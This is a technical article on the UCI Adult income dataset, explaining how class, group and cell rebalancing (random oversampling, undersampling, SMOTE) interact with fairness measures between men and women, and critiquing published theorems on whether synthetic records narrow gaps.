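# Oversampling and fairness in income prediction: the UCI Adult census dataset

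## The Adult dataset, resampling and measures of fairness

The Adult dataset, also known as Census Income, is a table of 48,842 people that researchers use to test machine learning programs. Each row describes one respondent to a United States census survey of March 1994. The programs use 14 attributes, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person's income was above $50,000 a year. About a quarter of the people had incomes above that threshold, and about a third were women.

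People who train models on Adult often rebalance it first by copying records, deleting them or generating synthetic ones until the two income classes, or the two sexes, are equal in number. Usually they want the model to identify more of the high earners, but sometimes they want it to treat men and women more alike. Published experiments disagree about whether rebalancing helps with the second aim, and much of the disagreement arises because people use the same term for different operations.

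### Where the data come from

Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics extracted the records, and in 1996 he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of test data. According to the repository's page, *Adult* (1996), he kept people older than 16 who worked at least some hours a week, had an adjusted gross income above $100 and carried a survey weight above 1. The donors named their source only as the "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) matched Adult column by column against census files and identified the source as the annual income supplement to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households.

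The incomes in the Adult dataset are from 1993, although people usually describe the task as predicting income in 1994. The survey's employment and income data refer to the preceding year, according to the *Current Population Survey* page of ICPSR, the archive that distributes the file. The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty, and Valuation of Noncash Benefits* used the same March 1994 interviews to report incomes for 1993. The Bureau also warned that the survey missed about 8 percent of people overall and as many as 29 percent of Black men aged 20 to 24.

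The original survey aimed to represent the whole population, but Becker's extract is not representative, and its surplus of men is one sign of this. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) also covers KDD Census-Income, a related dataset that comes from the 1994 and 1995 surveys and includes people aged 0 to 90. Women make up 52 percent of that dataset but 33 percent of Adult, so they are a minority in Adult because of how Becker selected records, not because of the underlying population.

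Six of the 14 attributes are numeric: age, years of education on a 16-step scale, hours worked per week, capital gains, capital losses and a "final weight". The other eight are categorical: type of employer, education again (as a named level), marital status, occupation, relationship within the household, race, sex and native country. The appendix to *Retiring Adult* (2021) explains that the Census Bureau computed the final weight to make the sample representative, not to describe the individual, and that many researchers drop it. The relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", which *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) calls near-perfect predictors of sex, so deleting the sex column does not remove information about sex from the data.

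Some 3,620 rows have a missing value. Many researchers discard them, which leaves 45,222 people. This raises the share of high earners from 23.93 to 24.78 percent, according to the donors' notes, reproduced on the University of Toronto's page *The Adult dataset*. Small differences in counts between papers are often due to these discarded rows.

Kohavi used Adult to compare learning algorithms, not to study fairness. The first fairness paper to use it, as far as Ding and colleagues know, was by Calders and colleagues in 2009. They chose it partly because it records attributes such as sex and race. By 2021, more than 300 other fairness papers had also used it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 558 articles, found that 118 used Adult and 81 used COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records from Florida.

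### Four cells and two imbalances

Two classes (high earners and everyone else) and two groups (men and women) make four cells. Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, give the counts for the full table:

| | Above $50,000 | $50,000 or less | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9,918 | 22,732 | 32,650 | 30.4% |
| Women | 1,769 | 14,423 | 16,192 | 10.9% |
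| Total | 11,687 | 37,155 | 48,842 | 23.9% |

The base rate is the share of a group in the positive class, here the high earners. In Adult it is 30.4 percent for men (9,918 of 32,650) and 10.9 percent for women (1,769 of 16,192), so men are nearly three times as likely as women to be high earners.

The dataset is imbalanced by both class and group. Low earners outnumber high earners 3.2 to 1, and men outnumber women 2.0 to 1. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, give each ratio its own symbol, because a dataset can be balanced on one and imbalanced on the other. The two ratios don't determine the mix of men and women within each class. There are 1.6 men for every woman among low earners and 5.6 among high earners. Women who are high earners make up only 3.6 percent of all records, so a model could misclassify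 all of them and still be right about more than 96 percent of people.

Adult has five racial categories, and most researchers merge the four non-white ones. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* counts 38,903 white people and 6,319 others in the 45,222 complete rows. Dividing the data by sex and class gives four groups, while adding all five racial categories gives 20, some of them very small.

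### Three meanings of "oversampling the minority"

To someone who works on imbalanced data, the minority is the smaller class. To someone who works on discrimination, it is the smaller or the disadvantaged group. In Adult the phrase "oversampling the minority" can thus mean adding high earners of either sex, adding women of any income, or adding high earners separately among men and among women. The full table shows how much each would take:

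| Operation | What becomes equal | Records to add |
|---|---|---|
| Class balancing | High earners and low earners | 25,468 high earners |
| Group balancing | Men and women | 16,458 women |
| Cell balancing | High and low earners within each sex | 12,814 men and 12,654 women, all high earners |

Class balancing uses only income, group balancing uses only sex, and cell balancing uses both. Class balancing and cell balancing each add 25,468 records, all of them high earners, but in different proportions of men and women. Readers therefore cannot tell these two methods apart if a report gives only the class totals before and after resampling.

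Cell balancing still leaves more men (45,464) than women (28,846). Some researchers go further and bring all four cells up to the size of the largest, 22,732, which balances class, group and cell together and adds 42,086 records to the original dataset. The method that Dablain and colleagues call Fair Oversampling balances income only within each sex, adding high earners until they match the number of low earners.

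When one author finds that oversampling Adult widened the gap between men and women and another finds that it narrowed the gap, the first thing to check is which of these operations each used.

### Copying, deleting and interpolating

Researchers can reach any of the three targets by different methods, of which random oversampling is the simplest. The researcher picks a record at random from the part of the data that is too small, adds a copy of it to the data, and repeats until the sizes match. The copies add no new information, but a record that now appears three times counts about three times as much in training.

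Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) explain in *SMOTE* that copying records can lead a decision tree, a model that classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no splits, to draw a small region around each copied record, which helps little in classifying new people who are merely similar. They demonstrated this on mammography data with about 233 positive cases in each training set. As they increased the copying to five times the original number, the trees grew much larger than those trained on synthetic records and found fewer of the positive cases.

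Random undersampling deletes records at random from the group that is too large. It adds no synthetic or duplicate records, but it can discard much of the data. Balancing the classes of the full Adult dataset this way means deleting 25,468 of the 37,155 low-earner records, more than two thirds.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, is the method that Chawla and colleagues proposed in place of copying. It creates new records between existing ones:

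1. Take a record x from the class that needs more records.
2. Find the five records of the same class that are nearest to x, by ordinary straight-line distance across the attributes.
3. Pick one of the five, z, at random.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and create the new record x′ = x + λ(z − x).

In the original paper's example, x = (6, 4) and z = (4, 3), so the difference z − x is (−2, −1). With λ = 0.3, the new record is (6 − 0.6, 4 − 0.3) = (5.4, 3.7), three tenths of the way from x to z. In Adult, with the same λ, a high earner aged 38 who works 40 hours a week and a neighbour aged 48 who works 50 hours would yield a synthetic person aged 41 who works 43 hours. This person is also labelled "above $50,000", although nobody has observed their income. The method assumes that a person whose attributes lie between those of two high earners is also a high earner.

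(The published pseudocode differs slightly from this description. It draws a fresh random number for every attribute, which places the new record anywhere in the box between x and z, while the text and the worked example put it on the straight line. The line is the version that became standard.)

To balance Adult's classes, SMOTE has to create about 2.2 synthetic records for every real high earner. It finds each record's neighbours by distance. Capital gains in Adult run from 0 to 99,999 and age from 17 to 90, so unless the researcher first rescales the attributes, the choice of neighbours depends almost entirely on capital gains.

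Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, break the rule down into six decisions: which records serve as starting points, how many new records each one gets, which neighbour it is paired with, where the new record is placed, whether to filter the results, and whether to generate records once before training or repeatedly during it. The original SMOTE uses the simplest option for each, and every record in the smaller class is a starting point with equal weight. None of the six decisions involves a protected group, so a researcher who wants to balance cells has to add the group, for instance by running the procedure separately for women and men with different quotas.

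### The trouble with categories

Interpolation makes sense for age and hours, but not for Adult's eight categorical attributes. If 0 stands for female and 1 for male, a point three tenths of the way from a woman to a man has a sex value of 0.3, which matches neither category.

Chawla and colleagues therefore proposed a variant, SMOTE-NC (for "nominal continuous"), and tried it on Adult. When it calculates the distance between two records, each categorical attribute on which they differ counts as a difference of M, the median of the standard deviations of the numeric attributes in the smaller class. For example, a record with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and the categories A, B, C differs in two categories from one with 4, 6, 5 and A, D, E, so the distance between them is the square root of 3² + 4² + 2² + M² + M². The new record gets its numbers by interpolation as before, and each of its categorical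 attributes takes the most common value among the nearest neighbours.

That vote favours whichever sex is already more common. Women are only 15 percent of Adult's high earners. If the five neighbours were drawn at random from the high earners, at least three would be women less than 3 percent of the time, so fewer than 3 percent of the synthetic high earners would be women. The real effect should be milder, since a difference in sex increases the distance between records and women resemble each other in occupation and household role. Because each category has its own vote, the results can also contradict one another, as with a "wife" whose sex is male. Running SMOTE-NC inside a single cell removes the bias towards the more common sex, since all the neighbours there have the same sex.

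Adult was the exception among the datasets in the original paper, because SMOTE-NC did worse on it than plain undersampling. Chawla and colleagues judged models by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives across all possible cut-offs. When they ran ordinary SMOTE on the numeric attributes alone, it did no better. They hypothesized that some numeric attributes vary so widely among high earners that the synthetic records land among the low earners and cause false alarms. In support, they noted that results got worse once the synthetic records exceeded half the number of real ones. They did not measure results for men and women separately, but their findings are a reason not to expect much from synthetic high earners in Adult.

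### Only the training data

Researchers split a dataset into a part for training the model and a part for testing it. Adult's donors supplied such a split, with 32,561 rows for training and 16,281 for testing. Resampling should come after the split and apply only to the training rows.

One reason is leakage. If a researcher copies records before splitting the data, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and a model can then score well by memorizing records. Synthetic records can cause similar leakage because one may lie between a training record and a test record.

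The test set also has to keep its natural class proportions, because some measures depend on them. If a model finds 60 percent of high earners and wrongly flags 10 percent of low earners, then with Adult's real mix, 65 percent of the people it flags are high earners. On a test set with equal classes, the same error rates would give 86 percent. Intharah and colleagues estimate, from a random sample of 300 published applications of SMOTE, that 37 percent resample the whole dataset before splitting it, so it is worth checking the methods section when an applied SMOTE paper reports a good score.

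### What counts as the favourable outcome

Calling a gap between men and women unfair requires knowing which prediction benefits the person. Nothing in the Adult dataset determines this. No bank or employer ever acted on these predictions, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the task "contrived". Fairness researchers therefore assume a use for them. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that such predictions could help evaluate the credit risk of loan applicants. Under that assumption, the bank lends to applicants predicted to be high earners, and it turns away a creditworthy woman when the model wrongly classifies her as a low earner.

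The convention matters most for people whom the model wrongly predicts to be high earners. In the loan story, the mistake benefits them, so women are at a disadvantage if it happens more often to men. If a tax office used the same model to choose whom to audit, every number would stay the same, but the higher rate of false positives would burden men. Nearly all work on Adult follows the loan story, with women as the disadvantaged group.

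It also assumes that the label is correct, as Dablain and colleagues state openly. The measures below compare predictions with the incomes people reported, except for statistical parity, which does not use the reported incomes. Whether women's pay in 1993 was fair is a separate question.

### Measures from a split confusion matrix

Most models estimate each person's probability of being a high earner and classify the person as one if the probability is above a threshold, normally 0.5. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual proportions. For example, 30 percent of the people given a probability of 0.3 should be high earners. A model can be calibrated for the population as a whole but not for women.

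Once the threshold is set, there are four possible results for each person: true positive (TP, a high earner whom the model finds), false negative (FN, a high earner whom it misses), false positive (FP, a low earner whom it predicts to be a high earner) and true negative (TN, a low earner whom it classifies correctly). The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. For fairness one needs a matrix for each group, eight numbers in all, as Brzezinski and colleagues set it out. Here is an invented test set of 2,000 men and 1,000 women, with base rates close to Adult's:

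| | TP | FN | FP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 390 | 210 | 140 | 1,260 |
| Women | 50 | 50 | 18 | 882 |

The measures follow from these numbers. Differences here are always men minus women, so a positive value means that men do better.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | Men 0.65, women 0.50 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Men 0.10, women 0.02 |
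| Equal opportunity difference | Difference in true positive rates | 0.15 |
| Average odds difference | Mean of the differences in true and false positive rates | 0.115 |
| Statistical parity difference | Difference in the share predicted to be high earners | 0.265 − 0.068 = 0.197 |
| Precision, everyone | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.736 |
| F1 score, everyone | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.678 |
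| Balanced accuracy, everyone | Mean of the true positive and true negative rates | 0.780 |

The equal opportunity difference compares men and women only among people who actually are high earners. In the loan example, it compares creditworthy men with creditworthy women, and the women are 15 percentage points less likely to be approved.

The average odds difference is the average of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so if the true positive rate is 10 points higher for men and the false positive rate is 10 points higher for women, the average is zero. Some authors therefore take absolute values before averaging. A related measure, the violation of equalized odds, adds the two absolute gaps without halving them, which gives 0.23 in the example and can reach 2. The direction of subtraction also differs between papers.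 Brzezinski and colleagues subtract the unprotected group's value from the protected group's, which reverses every sign. Dablain and colleagues define the equal opportunity difference in words as above, but their printed formula mistakenly adds the gap in false positive rates. Their results for Adult match the definition in words.

The statistical parity difference compares how often the model predicts a high income for men and for women, regardless of their true incomes. When base rates differ, even a perfect model has a nonzero difference. In Adult, it would be 30.4 − 10.9 = 19.5 percentage points. The other two differences would be zero for that model, so a researcher who tries to shrink all three at once is pursuing conflicting goals.

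Accuracy is a poor measure of fairness. In the example, the model is right about 93 percent of women and 83 percent of men, although it does worst on high-earning women. Real models show the same pattern. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard linear model, on Adult and found it 92.7 percent accurate for women and 85 percent accurate overall. They attribute the higher accuracy for women to the $50,000 cut-off, which so few women exceed that predicting "no" for a woman is nearly always correct.

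This is also why people who work with imbalanced classes prefer the F1 score or balanced accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either of them is low, and it ignores true negatives, which are easy to get on Adult. Balanced accuracy includes true negatives but weights the two classes equally, whatever their size. A model that predicts that nobody is a high earner is 76 percent accurate on Adult, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Both scores are normally calculated from one confusion matrix for men and women together, so the 50 women whom the model missed in the example are counted only as part of the 260 missed high earners.

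## How balancing changes the share of high earners in each group

Class balancing does not use sex, but it changes the share of high earners by different amounts among men and women. The numbers of high and low earners of each sex are enough to calculate those changes and to predict which people a well-behaved model would reclassify.

### Class balancing multiplies the odds

The odds of high income in a group are its number of high earners divided by its number of low earners. In the full Adult table, they are 9,918 / 22,732 = 0.436 for men and 1,769 / 14,423 = 0.123 for women. Balancing the classes by copying high earners' records requires 37,155 / 11,687 = 3.18 records for every original high earner. Because the copies are drawn at random, this multiplies the odds for both men and women by 3.18 on average.

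| | High earners before | High earners after | Low earners | Odds before | Odds after | Base rate before | Base rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9,918 | 31,531 | 22,732 | 0.436 | 1.387 | 30.4% | 58.1% |
| Women | 1,769 | 5,624 | 14,423 | 0.123 | 0.390 | 10.9% | 28.1% |

Random undersampling leads to the same base rates by removing low earners instead of adding high earners. It keeps all the high earners and 11,687 low earners, of whom about 7,150 are men and 4,537 are women.

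The factor of 3.18 also applies when the population is divided in other ways, including by race. A group with base rate b ends up with a base rate of 3.18b / (1 − b + 3.18b), so a group that starts at 15 percent would end at 36 percent.

Whether this brings men and women closer together depends on how one compares them:

| Comparison | Original data | Classes balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Men's base rate minus women's | 19.5 points | 30.1 points |
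| Men's base rate divided by women's | 2.78 | 2.07 |
| Women's share of low earners divided by men's | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| Men's odds divided by women's | 3.56 | 3.56 |

Balancing widens the difference between the groups' shares of high earners by more than half, but moves the ratio of those shares closer to one. The balanced data therefore look less fair by the statistical parity difference, which subtracts one share from the other, and fairer by the ratio. If the ratio is taken between the shares of low earners instead, the balanced data look less fair. Only the odds ratio stays the same, because balancing multiplies both groups' odds by the same factor.

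Raising the multiplier widens the difference between the two base rates only up to a point. If the multiplier kept growing, both rates would approach 100 percent and the difference would vanish. For Adult's two odds, the difference peaks at 30.7 points, when the multiplier is 4.3, so balancing the classes produces nearly the largest difference possible with any multiplier applied to both groups' odds.

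These figures are for the training labels, and the gap in a model's predictions on the test set may differ from 30 points.

### Balancing one variable can unbalance another

Class balancing also reduces women's share of all records from 33.2 to 27.0 percent. Women are 38.8 percent of low earners and 15.1 percent of high earners, and giving the two classes equal weight makes their overall share the average of those figures.

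Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, prove a general version of this for two yes-or-no variables. In Adult's terms, balancing the classes changes women's share of the records by

(½ − share of high earners) × (women's share of high earners − women's share of low earners).

For Adult this is 0.261 × (−0.237) = −0.062, the six-point drop just described. The proposition specifies when such a change moves a group's share further from one half. If the group and the class are both under-represented, this happens when members of the group are less likely than others to belong to the class, as is the case for women in Adult. Had women been over-represented among high earners, class balancing would have raised their share of the data.

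Their example shows that a balanced group can become unbalanced. Suppose a quarter of the records are positive, every positive record belongs to group 1, and so does a third of the negative ones. Group 1 then makes up exactly half the data (¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓). After class balancing it makes up two thirds (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓). (The paper prints one third at one point, but its own proof gives a bias of one sixth, which means two thirds.)

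Group balancing makes the class imbalance worse. It makes each woman count 2.02 times, which gives 3,567 high-earning and 29,083 low-earning women. Both numbers grow by the same factor, so the share of high earners is still 10.9 percent among women and 30.4 percent among men. But women, who have the lower share, now make up more of the data, so the overall share of high earners falls from 23.9 to 20.7 percent. The ratio of low to high earners rises from 3.2:1 to 3.8:1.

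Balancing the income classes and then the sexes still leaves base rates of 58.1 percent for men and 28.1 percent for women. It also makes the classes unequal again, since high earners then make up 43 percent of the data.

### Setting both base rates equal

Cell balancing multiplies the number of high earners by 2.29 for men (22,732 / 9,918) and by 8.15 for women (14,423 / 1,769), so that high earners make up 50 percent of each group. Women's share of the records rises to 38.8 percent, whereas using one multiplier for both sexes would lower it to 27.0 percent.

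Balancing can also equalize base rates at a value other than 50 percent. Joint balancing, as Schrouff and colleagues call it, weights each cell so that income and sex become statistically independent while the overall shares of high earners and of women stay the same. On Adult, both sexes would then have a base rate of 23.9 percent, with the equivalent of 7,813 high-earning men and 3,874 high-earning women. Schrouff and colleagues also list making all four cells the same size as a way to implement joint balancing, though that changes the overall shares. The two versions have quite different effects on the number of people predicted to be high earners.

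### From odds to thresholds

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular person is a high earner equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how common the person's attributes are among high earners compared with low earners. Random copying or deletion changes the population odds but not the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, then, that an ideal model gives someone the probability p when trained on the original data. After balancing with multiplier w, the odds p / (1 − p) become wp / (1 − p). The usual cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, so the model now classifies the person as a high earner if wp ≥ 1 − p, which is the same as

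p ≥ 1 / (1 + w).

A researcher could get exactly these classifications from the original model by moving its threshold to 1 / (1 + w). When balancing makes a group's classes equal in size, w is the group's original number of low earners divided by its number of high earners, so this threshold equals the group's original base rate.

| Operation | Multiplier, men | Multiplier, women | Threshold, men | Threshold, women |
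|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or group balancing | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Class balancing | 3.18 | 3.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Cell balancing | 2.29 | 8.15 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Joint balancing at the original shares | 0.72 | 2.56 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

In the loan example, the original model rejects both a man and a woman who each have a 27 percent chance of being a high earner. Class balancing raises both probabilities to 54 percent, so the model accepts both. Cell balancing raises his to 46 percent and hers to 75 percent, so the model accepts only her. With joint balancing at the original shares, the model rejects both. Joint balancing at the original shares is also the only one of these operations that makes the standard for men stricter than in the original model.

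Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general formula for two classes. Multiplying the number of negative records by t / (1 − t) makes a learner with a threshold of 0.5 behave as if its threshold were t. With t = 0.239, the factor is 0.315, which is the fraction of Adult's low earners that undersampling keeps.

Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) conclude in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* that changing the class proportions alone cannot make a model better at separating the classes, because a common multiplier never changes which of two people has the higher probability. Cell balancing preserves the order within each sex but moves women up relative to men.

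*Horses or Zebras?* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, points out that when a logistic regression is well specified, oversampling changes only its intercept, the constant the model adds to everyone's score.

On Adult, class balancing would raise that constant by ln 3.18 = 1.16. Cell balancing would raise it by 0.83 for men and 2.10 for women. A model with a sex column can account for this difference by adjusting the coefficient for sex.

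A threshold also implies that some mistakes matter more than others. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) states that equal classes correspond to treating a missed positive as worse than a false alarm by the ratio of negatives to positives. Class balancing on Adult therefore treats one missed high earner as equal to 3.18 false alarms. With cell balancing, the ratio is 2.29 for men and 8.15 for women. Researchers rarely defend these ratios, which follow from the cell counts and not from anything about loans.

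The reason to cut at the base rate is that it maximizes balanced accuracy. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* shows that a suitably chosen threshold and balanced training both approach the best possible balanced accuracy as the amount of data grows. Class balancing is meant to maximize balanced accuracy for the whole population, and cell balancing for men and women separately, but neither is meant to equalize error rates.

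Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, start from the fairness target instead. They prove that resampling the four cells in the right proportions makes an ordinary classifier the most accurate one possible at a chosen level of disparity. For statistical parity, the two groups' thresholds move away from 0.5 in opposite directions, and the smaller group's moves further. On Adult, the women's threshold would fall about twice as far as the men's would rise. Their procedure finds the proportions by repeatedly resampling, training, measuring the disparity and adjusting. Cell balancing doesn't measure the disparity, so any equality it achieves depends on the data.

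### What the thresholds could do to errors

A simplified population shows how base rates alone can create gaps. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, consider a single attribute that follows a bell curve in each class, with the same spread but different centres. Suppose the centres are two standard deviations apart and the curves are identical for men and women, so that the sexes differ only in Adult's base rates. An ideal model that knows each person's sex would then have these error rates:

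| | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | False positive rate, men | False positive rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 72% | 48% | 8% | 2% |
| Class balancing | 88% | 70% | 20% | 7% |
| Cell balancing | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |

Class balancing narrows the gap in true positive rates from 24 to 18 points but widens the gap in false positive rates from 6 to 13, so the average odds difference stays at about 15 points. Cell balancing closes both gaps, but about 61 percent of the women whom the model predicts to be high earners would be low earners.

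The zero gaps depend on men and women having identical curves. If high-earning women resemble low earners more than high-earning men do, thresholds set at the base rates leave a gap. We can't determine whether they do from the four cell counts. Testing it requires experiments on the real data, which later sections describe.

### When the equivalence fails

The thresholds for cell balancing apply only if the model can distinguish men from women. Without a sex column, each person's multiplier is an average of 2.29 for men and 8.15 for women, weighted by the probability that a high earner with the same attributes is a man or a woman. If the attributes gave no information about sex, the weights would be 85 and 15 percent for everyone, the average would be 3.18, and cell balancing would have the same effect as class balancing.

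Adult is far from that extreme, since the relationship column records "husband" and "wife". A model without the sex column can still apply a threshold near 0.11 to wives and near 0.30 to husbands. For unmarried people it has weaker clues, such as occupation, so their thresholds fall in between. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) similarly shows that an optimal fair classifier corrects each person's threshold based on their estimated probability of belonging to each group. Group balancing doesn't change an ideal model's probabilities if the model has a sex column, but without one, the extra women pull the estimate for any set of men and women towards the women's rate.

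The learning method also has to respond to the changed odds, and Elkan argued that two standard methods hardly do. Naive Bayes, which treats attributes as independent within each class, tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so tripling the odds for someone with a predicted 1 percent chance of being a high earner raises that chance only to about 3 percent. Decision trees choose nearly the same splits whatever the class proportions, although pruning the branches afterwards is very sensitive to them. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and then choosing the decision threshold.

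SMOTE breaks the equivalence in another way, because it changes the likelihood ratio as well as the class odds. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) proves that random undersampling preserves that ratio on average, and notes that synthetic oversampling alters the distribution of the smaller class. Xia and Klusowski's error bound for SMOTE contains an extra term, absent for random copying, that shrinks only as the number of real positive examples to the power −1/d, where d is the number of attributes. With Adult's six numeric attributes, halving that term would take 64 times as many high earners.

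In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) used 8,000 Adult records to test whether balancing only multiplies the odds by a known factor. If it does, dividing by that factor should restore calibration. When Liu applied this correction to a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, trained with SMOTE, the calibration error (the average distance between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE distorts the distribution of attributes among high earners.

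In Liu's other results, the calibration error on Adult, averaged over gradient boosting and random forests, was 0.022 without resampling, 0.123 after random undersampling, 0.050 after random copying and only 0.024 after SMOTE. Tripling everyone's odds should raise this error about as much as undersampling did. SMOTE apparently raised the predicted probabilities for real people much less, perhaps because the trees learned to recognize the synthetic records, so the correction lowered those probabilities too much. For models like these, treating SMOTE as equivalent to a threshold of 0.24 overstates its effect.

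## Mathematical results on when added records narrow gaps

Whether balancing narrows the gap in errors between men and women depends on how the attributes of high-earning women differ from those of high-earning men. Two papers contain theorems about this. Neither gives a guarantee that holds for Adult, but their arguments help predict how balancing will affect the gap there.

### Making the two groups harder to tell apart

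In *On Improving Fairness of AI Models with Synthetic Minority Oversampling Techniques*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton (2023) set out to explain why SMOTE had reduced bias in earlier experiments. When the advantaged group is also the larger one, as in Adult, they add synthetic high earners to the disadvantaged group until its share of high earners roughly matches the other group's. On the full Adult dataset, this would take about 4,520 synthetic high-earning women, or 2.6 for every real one.

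Their first theorem concerns a statistic that Mark Schilling introduced in 1986 to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. One pools the men and women, finds each person's k nearest neighbours by attributes, and calculates

T = (number of person–neighbour pairs of the same sex) / (n × k),

where n is the number of people. T is close to 1 if men and women have very different attributes, and lower if they are mixed. Kanekar (2025), in *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*, uses the opposite count, the pairs that join the two groups, and notes that there are fewer of them the more the distributions differ.

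According to the theorem, adding synthetic high-earning women lowers T. In the proof, Zhou and colleagues place a synthetic woman between two real ones and assume that her nearest neighbours are more likely to be men than women, since most high earners are men. Under this assumption, she adds fewer same-sex pairs than the average person does, so T falls.

The second theorem connects distributions to predictions through the H-divergence. To calculate it, take a class of models H, such as all linear models, find the one whose share of positive predictions differs most between men and women, and double that difference. Zhou and colleagues adapted a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who studied models trained on one population and applied to another. With probability 1 − δ,

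- gap in the share predicted to be high earners ≤ ½d + 2√((v ln 2m + ln(2/δ)) / m)
- gap in error rates ≤ ½d + 2√((v ln 2m + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

Here d is the H-divergence measured on m men and m women, and v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is. The constant λ is the lowest sum of the error rates for men and women that any single model in the class can achieve. If adding synthetic records of women brings the two distributions closer, d falls and so do both limits.

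### Problems with the proof

The gap can grow even when its upper bound falls. For example, the gap can rise from 10 to 30 points while the bound falls from 60 to 40. On Adult, the bounds are also too high to be useful. For a linear model with 14 numeric inputs (v = 15) and 16,192 people of each sex, the square-root term alone is 20 points at 95 percent confidence, about the same as the actual difference in base rates. If the inputs include sex, the model class includes a model that predicts a high income for every man and no woman. Then ½d is 1, and the bound allows a gap of 100 points however many synthetic women the researcher adds.

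The theorem's gap is also a poor measure for real women, because Zhou and colleagues compare men with the whole oversampled group of women, including the synthetic ones. In the invented test set used earlier to illustrate the fairness measures, the model predicts a high income for 26.5 percent of men and 6.8 percent of women. Suppose one adds synthetic high-earning women until 30 percent of women are high earners, as among the men, and the model recognizes half of the new ones, as it does the real ones. It then predicts a high income for 16.4 percent of women, and the gap falls from 19.7 to 10.1 percentage points without any change to the model. Real women who apply for a loan still face the original gap. Adding training records also doesn't lower the limit on the gap for real women, because it doesn't change their attributes.

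The step about neighbours can fail too. Suppose men's and women's attributes differ so much that everyone's nearest neighbours are of their own sex, which makes T equal to 1. Synthetic women interpolated between nearby women will also have women as neighbours, so T stays at 1 and the theorem is false in this case.

Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, give another reason for doubt. They prove that with the usual five neighbours, SMOTE's synthetic records get closer to their starting records as the dataset grows, and here the starting record is always a woman's. However, the distance shrinks slowly, in proportion to (5/n)^(1/d), where n is now the number of records in the cell and d the number of attributes. For Adult's 1,769 high-earning women and six numeric attributes, that factor is still 0.38. High-earning men outnumber high-earning women 5.6 to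 1, so the assumption about neighbours may well hold where the two groups are thoroughly mixed, but there they were already similar.

Even when T falls, it may be only because there are more women. Formulas in *New multivariate tests for assessing covariate balance in matched observational studies* (2016) imply that if two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ have the same distribution, T should be about (n₁² + n₂²) / (n₁ + n₂)². With Adult's group sizes this is 0.557, and adding 4,520 women lowers it to 0.525. Zhou and colleagues state that T approaches 0.5 when the groups are well mixed, which is correct only for groups of equal size. One could correct for group size by comparing T with its values after randomly shuffling the sex labels, a procedure described in *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data* (2016).

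Nothing in the proof connects T to the H-divergence. To limit the gap in errors, an intermediate step uses a third measure, based on average straight-line distances between and within the groups. But expressing every attribute in units a thousand times larger would divide this measure by a thousand without changing anyone's prediction, so it can't limit the gap. For differences in error, Ben-David and colleagues themselves use another divergence, which is based on how often two models in the class disagree and is usually larger than the H-divergence.

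The case for this method therefore rests on experiments, not on the two theorems.

### How unequal cells create a gap

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measures the gap as the absolute difference in true positive rates between two groups in the real population, whatever data the model was trained on. The model has no sex column and uses a threshold of 0.5. The theorems cover any two groups, but in Adult the disadvantaged group is women.

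They begin by adding high-earning women until women's base rate equals men's. For a person with attributes x, this multiplies the predicted odds of a high income by

1 + (OR − 1) × s(x),

where OR is the ratio of men's odds to women's (3.56 in Adult) and s(x) is women's share of the high earners who have those attributes. If all the high earners with the same attributes are men, the odds do not change. If all of them are women, the odds rise by a factor of 3.56, and at women's overall share of 15 percent they rise by a factor of 1.39.

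Since this factor is never below 1, the model reclassifies some people as high earners and nobody as a low earner. The true positive rate therefore rises or stays the same for each sex. The gap narrows if the reclassified people include a larger share of all high-earning women than of all high-earning men. For example, if they include 20 percent of the women and 8 percent of the men, a 15-point gap shrinks to 3 points.

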